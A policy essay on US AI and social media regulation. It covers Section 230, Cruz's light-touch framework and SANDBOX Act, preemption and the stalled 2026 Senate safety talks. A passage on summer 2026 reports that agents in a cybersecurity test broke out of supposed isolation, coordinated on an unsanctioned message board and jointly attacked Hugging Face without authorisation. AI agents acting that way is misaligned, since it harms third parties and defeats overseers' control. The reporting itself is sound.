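The plaintiff in Los Angeles was a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had negligently designed their products and failed to warn of the dangers, and it awarded her $6 million. In the same week, a jury in Santa Fe decided a case that New Mexico's attorney general had brought against Meta under the state's consumer protection law. It found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms, and it set penalties of $375 million.

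Judges, rather than either jury, decided what Section 230 means. They had to separate the companies' own conduct from their users' posts. In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the woman's claims go to trial because they concerned features such as endless scrolling, which the companies had built themselves. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing a large group of similar lawsuits, allowed a narrower set of claims in 2023. She let claims about weak parental controls and age checks proceed, but held that Section 230 blocked claims about the algorithms that recommend posts.

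Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects companies that use those algorithms, so a company's liability for its recommendations still depends on where the plaintiff sues. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one court held that recommending a dangerous video to a child was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another held that arranging and recommending users' posts is part of publishing them and is therefore protected.

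Both 2026 verdicts rested on state law, so the moratorium might have affected cases like them. Cantwell had warned that the Blackburn deal would give social media companies a "brand-new shield" against lawsuits. Recommendation algorithms could count as AI systems, and the burden test applied even to long-standing common law such as negligence. Cruz's side replied that generally applicable laws were exempt. That seems the better reading for an ordinary negligence claim, which burdens AI companies no more than anyone else, but social media companies would still have had a new argument to make in court.

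### Would stricter rules have prevented it?

Even if social media harmed people, light regulation was not necessarily the reason. Europe had stricter rules than the United States on privacy and on hosting services' liability, and from 2018 the GDPR required many online services to get parental consent before processing young children's data.

Yet the problems appeared there too. The World Health Organization's European office (2024), in *A Focus on Adolescent Social Media Use and Gaming in Europe, Central Asia and Canada*, reported that 11 percent of adolescents showed signs of problematic social media use in 2022, up from 7 percent in 2018. In *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (2022), Esther Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues found that where fibre-optic broadband spread across Spanish provinces, hospitals diagnosed more mental and behavioural disorders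 among teenage girls but not boys. They measured fast internet access in general, so social media may account for only part of the effect.

Europe is an imperfect comparison because its teenagers mostly used the same American apps. For most of this period, Europe also lacked the kind of rule the critics want. Britain's code on designing online services for children took full effect only in 2021, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which bans using minors' personal data to target them with advertising, began to apply to the largest platforms in 2023. Australia went further in December 2025, when it began requiring platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts.

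Some evidence suggests that design rules change products. In *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (2024), Steve Wood, a former deputy head of Britain's privacy regulator, counted 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The companies announced 42 of them in 2021, the most of any year. Wood did not measure whether the changes made children healthier.

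The Facebook study is a harder problem for the critics because a law against addictive design or data collection from children would have done little about the harm it reports. When Facebook spread across colleges in 2004 and 2005, it had no algorithm choosing posts, and most of its users were adults. Braghieri and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

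But a later study undermines the assumption that people will leave products that are bad for them. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted $59 if everyone else stayed on, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave together. Many of them apparently used TikTok because others did, and would have preferred that nobody use it. Competition does not easily solve that problem, though a school or a government could.

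The argument that light regulation caused the harm is therefore weak, mainly because nobody has a good example of what stricter regulation would have achieved. There is a stronger argument that light regulation delayed a response, since Facebook was 22 years old when the Los Angeles jury found its owner negligent, and the companies had used Section 230 to try to keep such claims from reaching a jury.

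### Small firms and targeted laws

One of the two main replies from the moratorium's supporters was that state laws hurt small companies most. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called compliance with many state regimes "a complete barrier to entry" in a statement published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more were pending. The worry about small companies is reasonable, given how European privacy law affected small suppliers.

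However, the two state measures Cruz attacked most sharply in June were not aimed mainly at small firms. California's 2024 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Colorado's law, as passed that year, excused businesses with fewer than 50 employees from some of its duties when they used AI systems. A legislature can protect small firms by exempting them, although fifty different exemptions would still be a nuisance for a growing company.

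Will Rinehart, by then at the American Enterprise Institute, argued that a pause would give lawmakers time to write rules based on evidence. Blackburn answered that state laws provide that evidence, since Congress can watch how they work and choose the best. A ban on enforcing state laws would prevent Congress from learning most of this.

Cruz's other reply was that Congress can deal with particular harms through narrow laws. His main example is the Take It Down Act, which he wrote with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. The act criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, three days before the House voted for the moratorium. The law fits Cruz's idea of a light touch because it addresses a specific harm that had already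 appeared and does not regulate the rest of the industry.

His position on children and social media is harder to reconcile with his proposal for AI. The Kids Off Social Media Act, which he introduced with Senator Schatz, would bar children under 13 from having accounts and stop platforms from using personal data to recommend posts to anyone under 17. These rules would be set in advance for a whole industry and would apply whether or not a particular child had been harmed. In 2024 Cruz also called the Senate's passage of the Kids Online Safety Act, which includes a broad duty of care, "a major step forward" and said that Congress should "go farther", in remarks published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.

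By supporting these bills, Cruz accepts that light-touch regulation did not protect children on social media well enough. He doesn't have to accept that it was wrong in the 1990s, or that states should write the rules for AI. He can say that Congress should wait for evidence of harm and then act, as he is now trying to do for social media.

The difficulty is that Congress acts slowly. Sexual deepfakes began to spread online in 2017, and Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover them in 2019. The federal law came six years after Virginia's, even though the House passed it 409 to 2. Congress is likely to take longer on issues that divide the parties, such as how far companies should be held responsible for bias in hiring software.

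## From the Cruz framework to the catastrophic-risk talks, September 2025 to December 2026

Ten weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, Cruz returned with a broader plan. On 10 September 2025 he released an outline for federal AI legislation based on what he called "a light-touch regulatory approach", as quoted in R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*. It has five parts, which Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* describes in more detail:

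1. Promote innovation and growth, by waiving federal rules for some AI products, speeding up permits for infrastructure and opening federal datasets for training AI models.
2. Protect free speech, by stopping government censorship and resisting foreign censorship of Americans.
3. Prevent a "patchwork" of AI rules, by setting federal standards that would probably override state laws and by opposing "excessive" foreign regulation.
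4. Stop harmful uses of AI, such as impersonation scams and sexual deepfakes of children.
5. Defend human dignity, by giving more weight to bioethics in federal policy and opposing the use of AI for eugenics.

Cruz did not explain what federal standard would replace the state laws. None of the five parts dealt with catastrophic risks, such as AI helping somebody make a biological weapon, although a year later he was negotiating a bill on such risks.

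### How the SANDBOX Act would work

Along with the outline, Cruz introduced one bill, the *SANDBOX Act* (2025). It would create a federal regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets firms test products under temporary waivers from existing rules. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run it for products and business methods that use AI. Britain opened a sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and Kraus notes that even the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up.

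Imagine a company that wants to run trucks without drivers. A federal safety rule tells the driver of a truck stopped at the roadside to set out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes, which an empty cab cannot do. The company would go through these steps:

1. It applies to OSTP, naming the rule and describing the benefits of a waiver, the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. It might offer to put flashing lights on the cab.
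2. OSTP has 14 days to send the application to the agency responsible, here the Transportation Department. The department weighs the benefits against risks to health and safety, physical damage to consumers' property, and unfair or deceptive business practices. It has 90 days to decide and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that it does not object.
3. Suppose the department refuses, because motorists coming round a bend would not see the lights in time. The company can appeal to OSTP, which has 60 days to decide whether the appeal answers the objection. If OSTP thinks it does, the company gets its waiver despite the department's refusal.
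4. The company signs an agreement setting out its safety measures. It must tell the public that it is taking part, and report any harm to consumers within 72 hours.
5. The waiver lasts two years. The company can renew it four times, for ten years in all, and OSTP must agree unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken the agreement and failed to put things right.
6. Every year OSTP sends Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend. A committee has ten legislative days to consider a resolution making the changes, after which the resolution can go to the floor without the committee's approval.

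The bill limits Senate debate only on the motion to take up a resolution, so 41 senators could apparently still block the resolution itself, although Kraus describes this last step as safe from the filibuster. OSTP's list can include rules that companies haven't tested in the sandbox, because the office can recommend repealing a rule "for any reason".

The programme could waive almost any federal regulation, including those Congress ordered agencies to write. It could not waive acts of Congress, state laws or a consumer's existing right to sue for damages. A state that required a human driver could therefore keep the company's trucks off its roads, and a motorist injured in a crash could still sue the company.

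These limits affect some of the rules that businesses most dislike. For example, the US Chamber of Commerce wants the credit-refusal rule relaxed, but that rule appears in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as well as in the regulations under it. A waiver could change the details of the regulations, but lenders would still have to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit.

### Critics and backers

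J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Roll Call that companies with unsafe products "could get hall passes from the very rules designed to protect the public". In its *Letter opposing S.2750 (Cruz)*, the National Consumer Law Center objected to the length of the waivers, which it described as waivers "of federal law up to a decade". The length is correct, but the waivers would apply only to regulations.

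Cruz replied that a sandbox "is NOT a free pass", in remarks published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*. He said people using AI would "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". A company with a waiver would still be bound by statutes and could still be sued, but it would not have to follow the waived regulation, which is the purpose of the bill.

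The critics' best point is that the bill lets OSTP, a small office that advises the president on science, overrule agencies on safety, even when the agency has more expertise. The Transportation Department, for example, employs people who study truck crashes. OSTP would also be responsible for the programme itself, whose stated purpose is to encourage AI development. It could even apply for a waiver and, as Kraus points out, rule on its own appeal if an agency refused. It could revoke a waiver only if the company broke its agreement, so a company that complied could probably continue for the rest of its two years even if its trucks proved more dangerous than expected.

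Supporters see the same feature as an advantage. The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, praised the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators", in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework*. Meta liked its "broad scope". Microsoft was more cautious, thanking Cruz for his leadership and saying it looked forward to working on the bill. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, supports sandboxes but argued in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) that the United States needs better designed ones and could learn from other countries.

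The R Street Institute makes the best general case for the bill, which is that agencies rarely revisit their rules. It cites a 2017 Deloitte survey finding that agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations. The figure does not measure how many are obsolete. The rule on warning triangles worked well enough for decades, and became a problem only when companies began building trucks without drivers. But the survey suggests that agencies will not fix such problems quickly by themselves.

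### Waivers and the policy of the 1990s

Cruz presents the sandbox as part of the same light-touch approach that Washington took to the early internet. That approach, however, mostly meant not writing new rules. A sandbox applicant seeks relief from existing rules, which agencies wrote to prevent particular harms and which people may be relying on.

The Telecommunications Act set a partial precedent by letting the FCC stop applying rules that competition had made unnecessary. The 1997 Framework also called for revising or dropping old laws that hindered the internet. But the FCC judged its own rules, whereas Cruz's bill would let a White House office overrule the agency that wrote a rule.

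Waivers also treat companies less equally than internet policy did in the 1990s, when anyone could open an online shop without asking a regulator. To enter the sandbox, a company would have to persuade officials that its product deserved an exemption, while a competitor that had not applied would still have to obey the rule. This favours companies that can afford the lawyers, which is Cruz's complaint about European regulation. OSTP could reduce the problem by seeking waivers itself, since any company could then apply to use them.

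The Senate referred the bill to Cruz's own committee, where he could have scheduled a vote. By June 2026 it had no cosponsors and had seen no action since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*.

### Preemption after the moratorium

Cruz also vowed in September 2025 to revive the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. Republicans then tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

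In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that, in words Kraus quotes, "threaten to stymie innovation". It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Cruz had tried to use the same money against such laws in June. Like Clinton's memorandum of 1997, the order instructed federal agencies and could not itself override state law.

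The White House therefore still needed Congress, and it published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. In *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (2026), Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the framework took "some steps in the right direction" but lacked substance.

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. A state could still regulate hiring software, for example, but California could no longer make developers publish summaries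 of their training data.

The draft is much closer to the internet tax moratorium of 1998 than the 2025 proposal was. Both cover a fairly specific subject and have the same initial length. Unlike the tax act, the draft would also replace many state rules with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day.

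Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. Blackburn had complained in 2025 that Congress was offering nothing in exchange for preemption, but by 2026 the argument was about how much it should offer.

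### What changed in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Settra (2026) reported in *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* that within days members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. That same week Cruz and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, put forward a Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act, whose title recalls the fifth part of Cruz's framework.

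The administration was already reviewing advanced models before release. Trump had signed an order in June that made these reviews voluntary, but in August Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the process was unpredictable and its standards opaque (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). If they were right, companies faced few formal rules but still lacked the "predictable legal environment" that the White House had promised internet businesses in 1997.

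PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that technology executives were asking for regulation by September. Trump still opposed it, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But Cruz was by then negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, his Democratic partner on the Take It Down Act, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Cruz said publicly that the bill would "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

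Most of what is known about the bill's contents comes from people who would not give their names to Reuters. In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported the following terms, all still under negotiation:

| Reported term | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care | Two Senate aides |
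| They would have to design products to prevent "catastrophic risks" | One Senate aide |
| The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe | One Senate aide and one other person familiar with the talks |
| States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models | Two Senate aides |

Companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model. Thune's spokesperson declined to comment. Klobuchar confirmed that she wanted developers to work with government experts to "verify and test models", and Cantwell called for scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful ones.

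The reported power to block a model resembles the "prior approval" that Cruz had invited four executives to condemn in May 2025. Unlike prior approval, it would let a company release a model without waiting for permission, unless the government blocked the release, and a judge could review that decision. The difference would be small in practice if the law also required a government test before every major release, as Cantwell's proposal might.

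The negotiators also seemed to disagree about which risks to cover. Cruz mentioned only biological and nuclear threats, while Cantwell included "sophisticated cyberattacks". A bill limited to Cruz's two examples would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

### The talks stall

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, her article *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In that article, Cruz said that he was frustrated and that any committee vote "would have to be during a lame duck", the weeks between an election and the new Congress.

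The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Warner's office told Belmore that Cruz objected (*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The objection is weak evidence that Cruz opposes all safety rules, because unanimous consent would have passed the bill without a debate or a recorded vote, and a committee chairman working on a rival bill has reason to refuse that.

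The next day, Cruz also blocked Blackburn's attempt to pass a bill that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). This objection is harder to reconcile with his framework, because lawsuits after the fact are a fairly light form of regulation and the framework's fourth part promised action against digital impersonation.

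House leaders were no more eager to legislate. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that after AI executives met Trump at the White House, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not commit to a bill.

### Is AI too dangerous for the internet model?

Light-touch regulation works only if the government can safely wait until something goes wrong. That is tolerable for a misleading advertisement, because a court can order the company to stop and refund its customers. But if the first serious failure is an epidemic started with the help of an AI model, no fine would undo the damage, and the company might not have enough money to compensate the victims.

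Speed is the other concern. Congress took six years longer than Virginia to act against sexual deepfakes, and hundreds of AI agents can join an attack before anyone notices they are communicating. A developer can also release a new model to millions of people in a day.

The early internet also caused harm. In May 2000 a computer worm called ILOVEYOU spread around the world in about a day, and estimates of the damage run to billions of dollars. Unlike that worm, AI might cause mass casualties. The evidence for this is less direct, because in the Hugging Face break-in agents did something their developer had not authorised but caused nothing close to the harm in Obernolte and Trahan's definition. The case for acting early rests more on how bad the worst outcome could be, and on tests of what models can do, than on harm that has already happened.

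Cruz can accept much of this without abandoning his light-touch approach. According to the R Street Institute, he said in March 2025 that new AI rules should be narrowly tailored. A law on biological and nuclear risks would not affect most businesses that use AI, such as a company that sells software to dentists.

The US government made a similar exception during the 1990s, the period Cruz admires, when it required prior approval to address a particular security risk. Until 2000, American companies generally needed a licence to export software with strong encryption, which officials feared would help criminals and hostile governments. Netscape therefore gave most foreign customers a weaker version of its browser. The policy had limited success because foreign programmers could also write strong encryption, and the government eventually relaxed most of the controls. Rules on AI models could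 run into the same problem if developers abroad release equally capable ones.

### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 51 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). When they take over on 3 January 2027, Cruz will lose his chairmanship, and any bill that has not become law, including the SANDBOX Act, will lapse. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, would normally succeed him.

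She had published her own framework on 7 October. It gives the federal government a role in testing AI models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), and concentrates on "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She and Cruz have some common ground on those risks, which they may need because most bills will still require 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will therefore have to win over several Republicans, and Trump can veto any bill Congress passes.

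Democrats nevertheless hope to act quickly, and one senator has proposed a select committee on AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Democrats will also be able to subpoena companies. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists inquiries that members have already promised. Democrats also won several governorships, and Bracy (2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*) expects those wins to encourage more regulation in the states. More state regulation would give companies a stronger reason to seek preemption, just as they lose the chairman who has fought hardest for it.

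On 1 December Ed Markey, who helped write the Telecommunications Act as a member of the House, gave a different account of the 1990s in a speech in Washington. He credited the Act with speeding up the move to broadband, much as Cruz credits it with growth, according to Saxena (2026), in *Author of the 1996 Telecom Act, Sen. Markey Now Has a 6-Part Agenda*. But Markey also helped add the E-Rate programme to the Act, which supports internet access for schools and libraries and gives larger discounts to those in poor areas. Two years later he helped write the children's privacy act in the House. His AI agenda also combines protection and redistribution, with measures for children, workers, patients, civil rights and communities near data centres, and a plan for sharing the wealth that AI creates.
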